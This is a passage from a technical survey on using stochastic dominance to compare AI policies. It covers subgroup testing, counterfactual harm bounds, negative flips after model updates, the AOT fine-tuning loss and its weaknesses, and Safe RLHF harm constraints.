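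| Groups | Responses in each | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.73 |

With 100 groups, if a policy's true rate of harmful answers in one group is 10%, the bound allows an estimate from 0 to 30%. The reference's estimate is just as uncertain, so the comparison could miss a large loss.

For a language model, developers can reduce the margin of error on any prompt by sampling more responses. About 740 responses bring it down to 0.05 for a single prompt, but doing this for thousands of prompts takes a lot of computation. Extra responses to the same few prompts also don't show how a policy treats a whole group of users. A group that makes up 1% of users supplies only about 100 of 10,000 randomly chosen test cases. Evaluators can collect more cases from small groups, then weight each group by its real share of users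 when they compute the pooled result.

There is a strong case for choosing the groups before anyone sees the results. A developer who has seen them can merge a group that lost with one that gained, which may hide the loss, as it did when two prompts were pooled. A critic who tries enough ways of dividing the data will find groups that look worse by chance. Among 100 groups that an update doesn't affect, a test with a 5% false alarm rate flags about five.

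Huang and colleagues warn that noise can also mislead training. A learner searching for the best treatment for each subgroup may fit chance variation at particular quantiles, so that the median appears to improve while the tails become unstable. Evaluators therefore need test data that was not used to train the policy or choose the groups.

A list of groups fixed in advance will miss some problems. If evaluators notice a suspicious result in another group, they can add that group to the list and test it on new data. The list should start with groups for which a loss would be unacceptable even if everyone else gained. The number of test cases for the smallest of these groups limits how finely evaluators can divide the rest.

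## Whether individual users and episodes are better off

Dominance compares two distributions of outcomes, regardless of who receives which outcome. Suppose users 1 to 100 get rewards of 1 to 100 under the reference policy. Under a new policy, user 1 gets 100.5 and every other user gets 0.5 less than before. Sorted from lowest to highest, the new rewards are 1.5, 2.5 and so on up to 100.5, each 0.5 above the reference reward in the same position. The new policy therefore dominates the reference, although 99 of the 100 users are worse off.

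Someone who calls a new policy better than the reference may mean any of four things.

| Claim | What it requires | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Every episode improves | Each return is at least what the reference would have produced in that episode | Fails for 99 users |
| Each user's distribution improves | The new policy dominates for each user separately | Fails for 99 users |
| The pooled distribution improves | The new policy dominates over all users together | Holds |
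| The win rate is at least one half | A random outcome of the new policy beats a random outcome of the reference at least half the time, counting ties as half | Holds, at 50.5% |

Each claim implies those below it, as long as both policies serve the same mix of users. If every episode improves, a user's return under the learned policy exceeds any threshold that it would have exceeded under the reference, so that user's distribution improves. If the learned policy dominates for each user, it also dominates when users are pooled. Pooled dominance implies a win rate of at least one half, because two policies with identical distributions have a win rate of one half and raising one policy's quantiles cannot lower its win rate.

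None of the claims implies the one above it. Candidate A from the first section has a win rate of 68% against the reference but does not dominate it, while Candidate B dominates it with a win rate of only 58%. The example of the 100 users shows that pooled dominance doesn't imply improvement for each user. If both policies give a user a correct answer half the time, the two distributions are identical, but the new policy might fail exactly when the reference would have succeeded.

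For language models, a win rate usually compares two responses to the same prompt. Pooled dominance guarantees nothing about this kind of win rate. In the example, the new policy wins 1% of the time if we compare each user's new reward with their old one.

### Improving the distribution for every ranker

In *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization*, Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues (2026) train a policy to improve its distribution of outputs for each user separately, because users rank the same outputs differently. The new policy dominates the initial one for a given user if its average reward is at least as high under every reward function that agrees with the user's ranking. Equivalently, for every k, the new policy is at least as likely to produce one of the user's k favourite outputs. The method therefore needs rankings but no numerical rewards.

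Training can move probability from one output to another if every user ranks the second output at least as high as the first, because the move then preserves dominance for everyone. Suppose one user ranks four outputs a, b, c, d from best to worst, and another ranks them b, a, d, c. Both prefer a and b to c and d, so training can move probability from c or d to a or b. It can't move probability between a and b, because one user would be worse off. If the two rankings were exact opposites, training couldn't change the policy.

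The algorithm samples a set of outputs from the initial policy and goes through the users in random order. For each user, it moves probability to that user's favourite output from the outputs that all users rank below it. This produces a target distribution, and a standard reinforcement learning method then trains the policy to make outputs with a high target probability more likely.

Farajzadeh and colleagues tested this on Point Bot, a simulated robot that crosses a plane from a start to a goal. Two rankers both preferred shorter paths, but one also wanted the robot to avoid certain grey regions. The initial policy imitated demonstrations that reflected both rankers' preferences. One baseline trained on a weighted combination of the rankers' true rewards, which a real system would not know. The other, self-play preference optimization, learned from pairwise comparisons of trajectories.

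The dominance measure uses 100 trajectories from the improved policy and 100 from the initial one. It counts how many can be paired one-to-one so that the ranker prefers the improved policy's trajectory in each pair. The table gives reward changes in standard deviations of the initial policy's reward.

| | Combined true rewards | Self-play | Dominance method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward change, ranker 1 | +0.843 | +1.800 | +0.620 |
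| Reward change, ranker 2 | −0.404 | −0.223 | +0.438 |
| Reward change, equal mixture | +0.549 | +1.772 | +1.090 |
| Favourable pairs, ranker 1 | 79.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Favourable pairs, ranker 2 | 36.4% | 41.0% | 98.8% |
| Win rate, ranker 1 | 78.7% | 96.6% | 69.2% |
| Win rate, ranker 2 | 36.2% | 40.8% | 72.1% |

Only the dominance method improved the reward for both rankers, but self-play achieved a much higher average reward on the equal mixture. For ranker 2, 98.8% of the samples could form favourable pairs, but the win rate was 72.1%. The first figure is higher because it uses the best possible pairing, chosen after seeing all the trajectories. If one trajectory were drawn at random from each policy, the initial policy's would still be better for ranker 2 in up to 28% of cases.

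For ranker 2, the method came very close to full dominance between the samples, which would require 100% favourable pairs. The rule guarantees dominance only for the target distribution, which the trained policy approximates. The rule also becomes more restrictive as users are added. If ten users ranked outputs independently at random, they would all agree on the order of only one pair in 512. Real users agree more than that, but an experiment with two rankers can't show how much improvement would still be possible with thousands of users. Farajzadeh, Saeed and colleagues (2025) applied dominance across a range of reward functions in earlier work on imitation learning, *Imitation Beyond Expectation Using Pluralistic Stochastic Dominance*.

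### Why nobody can observe improvement in every episode

Some of a user's episodes may get worse even if that user's distribution improves. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, describe two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, so both dominate no treatment and have the same outcome statistics. But 10% of patients given treatment 2 die when they would have lived untreated, which never happens with treatment 1.

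Researchers can't observe that 10% directly in any trial, because each patient either receives the treatment or does not. Most episodes have the same problem, since nobody can observe what would have happened if a robot had taken another route or a user had received a different answer. Researchers can learn the distribution of outcomes under each policy from a randomised trial, but not which outcomes belong to the same person.

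Language models are a partial exception, because developers can run both versions on the same prompt. If each version always picks its most probable next token (a word or part of a word), it gives one fixed answer per prompt, and developers can compare the answers directly. If the versions sample at random, the comparison depends on how developers pair the random draws.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) runs models on the same random noise. This changes how their outputs are paired but not how likely each model is to give any output. Suppose a prompt has two possible one-token answers. The reference model gives the better one with probability 0.5, and the new model gives it with probability 0.6.

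| How the random draws are matched | New model worse | New model better |
|---|---|---|
| Shared noise | 0% | 10% |
| Independent noise | 20% | 30% |
| Least favourable matching | 40% | 50% |

The first row assumes a sampler that would still choose the same token if that token became more likely, as common samplers do. All three rows describe the same two models, so anyone claiming that a sampled model improves every episode has to state how they matched the two models' random draws. This choice can also affect rankings. In a test on 500 questions, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and a compressed copy of it tied for first place when the models used independent noise, but the original ranked above the copy when they shared noise.

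### Bounds on how many people lose

Data on one outcome per person can still put bounds on the share of people who are made worse off. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, calls this share the fraction negatively affected. If half of a website's users click under the old design and half click under the new one, the change may have affected nobody, or it may have stopped half the users from clicking and persuaded the other half to start. Kallus proves that even unlimited data reveal the exact share only in degenerate cases, where every observable group either gets the same treatment from both policies or has an outcome that is certain under one of the treatments.

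Suppose each outcome is a success or a failure, and a group's success rate is p under the reference and q under the new policy. The fraction negatively affected then lies between

average of max(p − q, 0)   and   average of min(p, 1 − q)

where the averages weight each group by its size. These are the tightest limits that the data allow. The lower limit counts the fall in success wherever a group's rate dropped. The upper limit holds because a person who loses must succeed under the reference and fail under the new policy, so a group can't contain more losers than it has people of either kind.

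In the earlier example, a new model did better than the reference in English but always failed in Swahili. Without data on language, the limits on the share of users who lose are 0 and 19%. Language data narrows them to 8% and 17%, which proves that some users lose. In general, the lower limit is above zero exactly when dominance fails within some group, so testing within groups can prove that some people lose but can't prove that nobody does.

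A similar bound applies to scores with many values. If the new policy raises the probability of scoring above some threshold by g, at least a share g of people must move from below the threshold to above it, so at most 1 − g can be worse off. In the example with 100 users, the largest such increase is one percentage point, so up to 99% of users could be worse off, and 99% are. When a policy dominates by a wider margin, fewer users can be worse off.

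Kallus applied the method to a French experiment comparing public and private job counselling. Switching from private to public counselling slightly raised the average rate of re-employment within six months. The lower limit on the share of people harmed was above zero, even after allowing for sampling error, when the analysis used information about participants, but zero when it did not. The switch would therefore leave some people unemployed who would otherwise have found work, although the data could not identify them.

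Evaluators can narrow the limits by making assumptions about how a person's two outcomes are related. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a correlation ρ between the two outcomes. If both are bell-shaped, the share harmed is

Φ[(m_ref − m_new) / s],   with s² = s_ref² + s_new² − 2ρ s_ref s_new

where m stands for a mean, the s terms with labels are standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose both standard deviations are 2 and the new mean is higher by 1, so that the new policy dominates. The share harmed is 13% if ρ is 0.9, 36% if ρ is 0 and 40% if ρ is −1. Without this model of how the outcomes are related, it could be as high as 80%. Data can't determine ρ, so Li and colleagues recommend reporting results for a range of plausible values.

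### Updates that break correct answers

Evaluators can see individual losses most clearly on benchmarks, where they can ask both versions of a model the same question. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) count negative flips, questions that the old version answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. They tested small open models, with seven to nine billion parameters, using no separate reasoning phase and no randomness in the answers. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, and the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version lost.

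| Benchmark | Qwen2.5 to 3: accuracy | Correct answers lost | Mistral v0.2 to v0.3: accuracy | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | +2.1 | 29.3% | +1.8 | 28.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +3.1 | 2.6% | +12.7 | 23.6% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | +7.5 | 5.2% | +1.8 | 55.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | +1.2 | 12.0% | +13.0 | 23.3% |
| MBPP (programming) | +2.8 | 13.5% | +9.4 | 14.0% |

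Accuracy rose with every update in the table, so every update passes a pooled dominance test. On MMLU-Pro, the new Qwen model missed 365 of the 1,245 questions that the old one had answered correctly, and correctly answered 428 that the old one had missed.

Some of these flips reflect luck, especially on multiple-choice questions. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) therefore sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions and tested whether each question's success rate had changed by more than measurement noise. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, average accuracy rose by 1.6 points, while 11.0% of questions reliably improved and 10.3% reliably got worse. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, while 15.3% of questions reliably improved and 12.7% reliably got worse. The newer Llama model did worse in physics, and the newer Qwen model did worse in law.

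The evidence that some questions got worse is stronger for Llama than for Qwen. When Cacioli shuffled the version labels, chance could explain the number of Qwen questions that got worse, but not the number of Llama questions. Some of the movement came from questions near the top or bottom of the scale, which could move in only one direction. In the Llama comparison, single answers generated without randomness were a poor substitute for repeated sampling. They missed 42% of the questions that reliably changed, and a quarter of the changes they flagged were not reliable.

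*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work that limits negative flips by requiring their rate to be zero or below a set constant during training. Another option is to keep the old version and send it the questions that the new one seems likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tried this with the riskiest 10% of questions in three cases, using signals that compared the two versions. Doing so repaired 27% to 31% of the negative flips, but clearly raised accuracy in only one case, by 1.8 points. In the other two, the old version's mistakes offset the repairs.

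### When distributional improvement is enough

Distributional improvement is enough when episodes are interchangeable. Someone who uses a system for thousands of routine tasks may care about the distribution of results but not about which task gets which result. Losses can also even out if they fall on different people over time. Suppose the update in the first example happens repeatedly, each time moving the lowest-scoring user to the top and taking half a point from everyone else. Each update makes 99 users worse off, but after 100 updates every user has gained 50 points.

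It can also be enough if the winners compensate the losers. In a single update, user 1 gains 99.5 points and the others lose 49.5 in total, so if points were money, user 1 could repay everyone and still keep 50. But the winners have to actually pay, and many harms are hard to compensate with money. For example, a user whose medication advice became dangerous gains nothing from better advice to someone else.

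Whether a fall below the reference counts as harm depends on what people can reasonably expect. The 2022 paper *A Causal Analysis of Harm* uses a default to distinguish harming someone from failing to benefit them. A waiter who receives no tip is not harmed in a country where nobody expects one. Similarly, a company whose software relies on a model's current answers has a stronger complaint about an update than someone trying the model for the first time.

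Where individual losses matter, banning all of them is usually unrealistic. Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, discuss a treatment that lowers the death rate by 28 percentage points in both women and men. It harms no women, but it saves 49% of men and kills another 21% who would have lived without it. They propose capping the share of people that a change could harm in the worst case consistent with the data. Groups switch to the new treatment in order of average gain divided by worst-case harm, starting with the highest, until the total worst-case harm reaches the cap. In their example, switching one group raises its success rate from 15% to 65% and could harm up to 15% of its members. Switching the other raises its rate from 55% to 95% and could harm up to 5%. The second group switches first, although its gain is smaller.

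Limiting harm may reduce the benefit only slightly. In a model of drug doses, Richens and colleagues found that a lower dose reduced expected harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%. However, *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026), which limits the chance that the next person does worse than under the default, points out that treating a random 5% of people would satisfy a 5% cap on that chance but give up most of the benefit.

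A cap on losses needs a fixed reference, because comparisons based on the share of people harmed can rank options in a cycle. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives a hypothetical example with three options for tuberculosis and outcomes ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for one sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
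| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths, 6 for the rest |

At most half of patients do worse on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at most half do worse on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, but at least two thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than on no treatment. Sawant and Stensrud conclude that it is better to compare average utilities, which can't produce such a circle and which tie here if the ranks serve as utilities. Stochastic dominance can't produce a circle either, but it doesn't limit how many people do worse. If a developer adds a cap on that share, updates that each stay within it can together exceed it, so the developer should compare each update with the original version as well as the latest one.

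## Fine-tuning so that preferred responses dominate rejected ones

Dominance can be a training objective as well as a test. In 2024 Melnyk and colleagues introduced Alignment via Optimal Transport (AOT), which fine-tunes a language model on human preference data with a loss that penalises violations of first-order dominance of preferred responses over rejected ones. But AOT does not compare the reward distributions of the learned and reference policies, so a model that meets its objective may still not dominate the reference.

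AOT builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, which trains on preferences without a separate reward model. DPO starts from the usual objective of average reward minus a KL penalty. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 6* gives the best policy for that objective in closed form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response, and Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

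r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

DPO replaces π* with the policy being trained. The implicit reward of a response is then β times its log ratio, plus a term that depends on Z(x). The log ratio is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the learned policy's probability for the response and the reference policy's. A log ratio of 0.7 means training has about doubled the response's probability, and −0.7 means it has about halved it.

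The data for DPO are prompts with two responses each, one that people preferred (the chosen response) and one that they did not (the rejected response). Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels when DPO subtracts one reward from the other. DPO then minimises the average of

−log σ(β × [chosen log ratio − rejected log ratio])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Melnyk and colleagues interpret this loss as a softened version of a condition on every pair, namely that the chosen response's log ratio is at least as high as the rejected one's.

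### From pairs to distributions

AOT replaces the condition on each pair with a condition on distributions, and it has two forms. The unpaired form collects the log ratios of all chosen texts into one distribution and those of all rejected texts into another, and requires the first to dominate the second. It therefore works when each prompt has only one response, marked good or bad. But because this form pools prompts, Z(x) no longer cancels, and the problems of comparing rewards without a common zero apply.

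The paired form uses the margin of each pair, which is the logarithm of a policy's probability for the chosen response divided by its probability for the rejected one. DPO's condition is equivalent to requiring that the learned policy's margin be at least as high as the reference's on every pair. The paired form only requires the distribution of the learned policy's margins to dominate the distribution of the reference's. In this example it does:

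| Pair | Reference's margin | Learned policy's margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 |

The learned policy's sorted margins are −2, 2 and 5, compared with −5, 1 and 4 for the reference. But the margin fell in two of the three pairs, and in pair 2 the learned policy now gives the rejected response the higher probability.

Both forms of AOT are weaker than DPO's condition. If every chosen response has a log ratio at least as high as its rejected partner's, dominance follows by the pairing argument in the first section, so a policy that met DPO's condition on every pair would satisfy both forms. Training normally produces a policy that meets it on only some pairs. For such a policy, Melnyk and colleagues are right that methods working pair by pair do not imply alignment at the level of distributions.

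### Turning dominance into a loss

Training needs a number that changes gradually as the policy changes. AOT takes the gap between two quantile functions, applies a penalty h to it, and averages over all quantiles:

loss = ∫₀¹ h(Q_U(p) − Q_V(p)) dp

U is the distribution that should dominate and V is the other one. Several penalties are possible:

| Penalty on a gap g | Effect |
|---|---|
| 1 if g < 0, otherwise 0 | Measures the share of quantiles in violation, but gives training no direction to move in |
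| max(−g, 0) | Measures the average shortfall, and pushes as hard on small violations as on large ones |
| max(−g, 0)² | Pushes less as a violation shrinks, so many small violations can remain |
| max(m − g, 0)² | Keeps pushing until the gap reaches a margin m |
| log(1 + exp(−βg)) | Pushes at every gap, even after dominance holds |

Melnyk and colleagues got their best results with the last of these, the logistic penalty.

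A theorem from optimal transport makes the loss easy to compute. For any convex h, the integral equals the lowest average of h(u − v) over all ways of pairing values of U with values of V, and pairing equal quantiles achieves that minimum. With samples of equal size, the loss can be computed by sorting both lists, subtracting them row by row, and averaging h over the differences.

Pairing the chosen and rejected values in sorted order minimizes the total of a convex penalty on the gaps between them. Suppose that a pairing matches the lower of two chosen values with the higher of two rejected values, and the higher chosen value with the lower rejected one. Swapping the partners leaves the sum of the two gaps unchanged but brings the gaps closer together, so the total penalty can't increase. Repeating such swaps ends in sorted order, so the computer can sort the values instead of searching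 through the pairings.

A batch of three prompts illustrates the procedure for the unpaired form.

| Prompt | Chosen log ratio | Rejected log ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.9 |
| 3 | 1.0 | −0.8 | 1.8 |

The second pair is in the wrong order. AOT sorts each column separately and, in this example, applies the squared hinge penalty with a margin of 0.5.

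| Rank | Chosen | Rejected | Gap | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.5 | −0.8 | 0.3 | 0.04 |
| Middle | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| Highest | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |

Every gap is positive, so the chosen values dominate. The loss is 0.20/3, or about 0.067. If we kept the original pairs, the same penalty would average 0.707, almost all of it from prompt 2.

The training step then holds this matching fixed and adjusts the model to widen the gaps. It does not push down the rejected response to prompt 2, because sorting has matched its log ratio of 0.4 with the 1.0 from prompt 3, and that gap already exceeds the margin. This leaves uncorrected half of the error that a pair-by-pair method would correct most strongly. Soft sorting, an alternative, replaces the ranks with a smooth approximation, so training also accounts for how the order might change.

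With the logistic penalty and β = 0.01, the setting Melnyk and colleagues chose, AOT and DPO change the model in nearly the same way early in training. The push on a pair is proportional to σ(−0.01 × gap), which is very close to one half for every gap in the example, however the values are matched. It falls to 0.27 only when the gap reaches 100, so the two methods diverge once log ratios differ by tens or hundreds.

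The paired form is even closer to DPO. The two losses are identical when the batch contains one pair, and also in larger batches as long as the pairs' margins have the same order under the learned policy as under the reference.

The value of the loss doesn't show whether dominance holds. With the same squared hinge penalty and margin, gaps of 0, 0 and 0 satisfy dominance with a loss of 0.25, while gaps of −0.1, 0.6 and 0.6 violate it with a lower loss of 0.12. An implementer therefore has to check the sorted gaps directly.

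### How the violation shrinks with data

Melnyk and colleagues prove that training on n examples brings the expected loss on new texts from the same source to within a constant times 1/√n of the lowest that any policy in the class can achieve. If some policy in the class achieves dominance and the penalty is the squared hinge without a margin, the expected violation is at most a constant times 1/√n, so four times as much data halves the bound.

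The proof assumes that log ratios are bounded, that they change smoothly with the model's parameters, and that training finds the exact minimum of the loss over the whole dataset. The constant in the bound also grows with the square root of the number of trainable parameters. With a million parameters and 60,000 examples, the square root of the ratio of parameters to examples is about 4, which probably puts the bound above the loss's maximum value. The theorem gives the rate at which the violation shrinks, but no useful limit for a particular fine-tuned model.

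Training sorts small batches instead of the whole dataset. The hardware in the experiments limited each batch to 35 samples per processor. A type of text that makes up one example in 1,000 appears in only about 3% of 35-sample batches, so each training step provides little information about the extreme quantiles, where a dominance requirement is supposed to give the most protection.

### Results from 2024

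The main experiments used UltraFeedback, a dataset with more than 60,000 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. Melnyk and colleagues fine-tuned five open models with seven or eight billion parameters and compared both forms of AOT with DPO, IPO and KTO. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss around a target margin to reduce overfitting. KTO needs no pairs and compares the reward of each text with the average reward of texts that have the opposite label.

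The main measure was AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares answers to 805 questions with GPT-4's answers. The table shows scores in percent with Llama 3 70B as the judge.

| Starting model | Before training | AOT unpaired | AOT paired | DPO | IPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merlinite 7B | 28.8 | 48.4 | 44.3 | 36.8 | 43.1 | 35.7 |
| OpenHermes 7B | 5.6 | 22.5 | 24.4 | 17.9 | 15.5 | 12.6 |
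| Starling 7B | 14.3 | 34.4 | 30.4 | 28.6 | 28.6 | 27.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.4 | 35.8 | 33.6 | 33.1 | 33.2 | 28.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 25.6 | 34.3 | 32.8 | 28.8 | 28.4 | 27.4 |

Both forms of AOT beat every other method on all five models. With GPT-4 as the judge, Merlinite's scores were lower but in the same order: 31.3 for the unpaired form, 29.9 for the paired form, 27.7 for IPO, 27.4 for DPO and 24.9 for KTO. Its score before training was 17.1.

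The evidence is stronger for the unpaired form. Across four random seeds on Merlinite, it averaged 48.1 with a standard deviation of 0.35. The paired form averaged 46.8 and IPO 45.7, each with a standard deviation of about 1.5, so chance could explain the difference. The paired form's 0.4-point lead on Llama 3 is also too small to be strong evidence.

Melnyk and colleagues describe their Merlinite model as the best seven-billion-parameter model on AlpacaEval at the time. But the May 2024 leaderboard they reproduce lists another, Storm-7B, with a length-adjusted win rate of 48.9%, compared with 31.7% for Merlinite.

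For Merlinite, both forms of AOT scored within about one point of DPO on six other benchmarks, which cover science, common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness and mathematics. The improvement was therefore mostly in the judge's assessment of the model's answers.

Other experiments varied the settings on AlpacaEval:

- Larger batches gave higher scores, as the theory predicts. This doesn't prove that sorting caused the gain, because larger batches also make the gradients of most training methods less noisy.
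- The logistic penalty did better than the squared hinge and least-squares penalties.
- Higher values of β, which keep the model closer to the reference, tended to lower the scores of all the methods.
- Hard and soft sorting performed about equally well, at 49.2 and 48.4 for the unpaired form and 43.8 and 44.3 for the paired form.

The unpaired form scored best when trained on a dataset with paired responses, although it doesn't need pairs. Melnyk and colleagues also trained Merlinite on BeaverTails and HelpSteer, two datasets with a single response per prompt. They added up each response's ratings for qualities such as safety and helpfulness, then treated responses with totals above the median as chosen and the rest as rejected. A good answer to a hard question could therefore count as rejected if most answers in the dataset scored higher.

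After training on BeaverTails, the model scored 56.3 with AOT and 43.5 with KTO on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. It had scored 42.0 before training. The two methods were within 0.7 points of each other on the five other benchmarks, and on all six after training on HelpSteer. These tests did not include AlpacaEval, so they do not show whether AOT improves general answers when real pairs are unavailable.

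None of the experiments measured whether the learned policy's responses dominate the starting model's. AlpacaEval measures only a win rate against GPT-4, which doesn't establish dominance. Melnyk and colleagues caution that AOT can amplify biases in the training data and is not enough to make a deployed model safe.

### Software and later work

Implementers don't have to write the AOT loss themselves, because the open-source TRL library includes it. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation lists it as `aot` for paired data and `aot_unpaired` for unpaired data, and recommends larger batches on each processor. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* gives β = 0.01 as the setting used for both in the original experiments.

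The TRL trainer requires each training example to have a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, so unpaired data may need extra code even with `aot_unpaired`. EasyDeL, another training library, names its options `aot` and `aot_pair`, so a setting copied from one library to the other might select the wrong form. EasyDeL's default β is 0.1, ten times the value that worked best in the original experiments.

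Independent evidence on AOT's performance is limited. In *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025) compared their own method with several variants of DPO, including AOT, and found that theirs did better. They tuned the general training settings for DPO and applied them to most of the other methods, which may have put AOT at a disadvantage.

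Other methods use optimal transport for different purposes. Li and colleagues match the tokens of a chosen response with similar tokens in the rejected one, and give the matching parts more weight in the DPO loss. *PLOT* (2026) measures the transport cost between a model's output distribution and a target distribution that represents human preferences. Neither method compares quantiles, so preference learning with optimal transport doesn't necessarily involve dominance. *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (Nguyen, 2025) covers preference alignment as one of many uses of one-dimensional transport, which sorting can solve.

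### What dominates what

A claim that a model "achieves stochastic dominance" after training with AOT could refer to any of these comparisons.

| Comparison | What should dominate | What it should dominate |
|---|---|---|
| AOT, unpaired | The log ratios of chosen texts | The log ratios of rejected texts |
| AOT, paired | The learned policy's margins | The reference's margins on the same pairs |
| Dominance over the reference policy | The rewards of responses that the learned policy generates | The rewards of responses that the reference generates |

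AOT establishes at most the comparisons in the first two rows. Both concern the probabilities that the policies give to texts already in the dataset, and neither policy generates responses during training. In the unpaired form, the reference policy only supplies the denominator of the log ratios, and the learned policy is not required to dominate it.

An example with a single prompt and three possible responses shows how far these comparisons can come apart.

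| Response | Quality | Reference's probability | Learned policy's probability | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 2 | 50% | 20% | −0.92 |
| Rejected | 1 | 40% | 5% | −2.08 |
| Not in the data | 0 | 10% | 75% | 2.01 |

The chosen response has a higher log ratio than the rejected one, which satisfies the unpaired form of AOT. The margin rises from 0.22 to 1.39, which satisfies the paired form. However, the learned policy now gives the worst response three times out of four. The reference dominates it in the quality of actual responses, with a 90% chance of quality 1 or better, compared with 25% for the learned policy, and a 50% chance of quality 2, compared with 20%.

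### Margins can grow while chosen responses become less likely

The example relies on the chosen response losing probability, and AOT does not prevent this. Subtracting 5 from all six log ratios in the worked batch makes each text about 148 times less likely but leaves every gap and the loss unchanged. The paired form has the same weakness, because lowering the log probabilities of both responses by the same amount does not change the margin.

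DPO's loss also depends only on differences, and researchers have seen the problem in practice. Preferred responses become less likely during training while the loss falls steadily, which *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls likelihood displacement. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that, on test data, the likelihoods of both chosen and rejected responses dropped sharply after DPO. It attributes this partly to the two responses in a pair often being similar, since lowering the probability of one can easily lower the probability of the other. Hugging Face notes that DPO usually widens the margin by making rejected responses less likely, not by making chosen ones more likely.

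In the AOT paper, Melnyk and colleagues plot the quantiles of the log ratios for chosen and rejected texts after training with AOT, DPO and KTO. The axis is labelled from −1000 to 0, which suggests that the chosen texts lost probability too. The loss per token may be modest. In a 300-token response, a log ratio of −100 means that each token became about 28% less likely on average.

If the training texts are sampled from the reference policy, any change from that policy lowers their log probability on average. This is because the average log ratio of the learned policy to the reference over such texts equals −KL(reference ‖ learned policy), which is never positive. The chosen texts could still gain probability.

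A chosen response can lose probability without harm, because a prompt usually has many good answers and the model might shift probability to another with the same meaning. *Unintentional Unalignment* calls such cases benign. It calls displacement catastrophic when the probability goes to much worse responses, such as ones with the opposite meaning, and reports catastrophic cases even when the model is trained on a single prompt with one-token responses.

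Developers can add a term to the loss that rewards high probability for the chosen texts. Hugging Face lists two methods that combine DPO with the ordinary supervised loss, one giving that loss a weight of 1 and the other 0.005. It also lists NCA, which has its own term for the absolute likelihood of each response. The TRL trainer can combine several losses, so developers could also add the supervised loss to AOT. A stronger supervised term leaves less probability for responses outside the data, but also makes the policy imitate the chosen texts more closely.

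The trainer records the average implicit reward of chosen responses as `rewards/chosen`. A value below zero means that, on average, the model assigns these responses a lower log probability than the reference does. To find out where the probability went, developers have to sample responses from the model and score them. Chittepu and colleagues do this during training, using the same transport theorem to compare the harm scores of responses from the learned policy and the reference.

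## Constraining the distribution of harm scores

Developers can constrain what users will see by sampling and scoring responses during training. The best-known such method for harm is Safe RLHF, which limits a model's average harm score. In March 2026, Chittepu and colleagues introduced Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), which compares the whole distribution of harm scores with the reference policy's. However, RAD's constraint is weaker than first-order dominance, and a policy can meet it even if its worst responses become more harmful.

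### A limit on average cost

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trains a reward model to score helpfulness and a separate cost model to score harm. Annotators compared pairs of responses on each quality separately. They also labelled each response safe or unsafe, and a response was safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. Training on the comparisons gives the more harmful response the higher cost, while training on the labels pushes the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. Zero is therefore the boundary between safe and unsafe responses on every prompt, which comparisons alone can't ensure.

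Ideally, every response would have a cost of at most zero. This is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead. Their method maximises

average reward − λ × (average cost − limit)

where λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, sets how heavily cost counts against reward. Training alternates between improving the policy and adjusting λ, which rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, and all of them gave a worse balance of helpfulness and harmlessness.

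Three rounds of Safe RLHF reduced the share of harmful responses from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, from 53.08% to 2.45%, as judged by human annotators. *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes a dataset of such judgements, shows that the distribution of the model's harm scores moved towards lower values after Safe RLHF. A limit on the average score can therefore improve much of the distribution, but it doesn't require that improvement.

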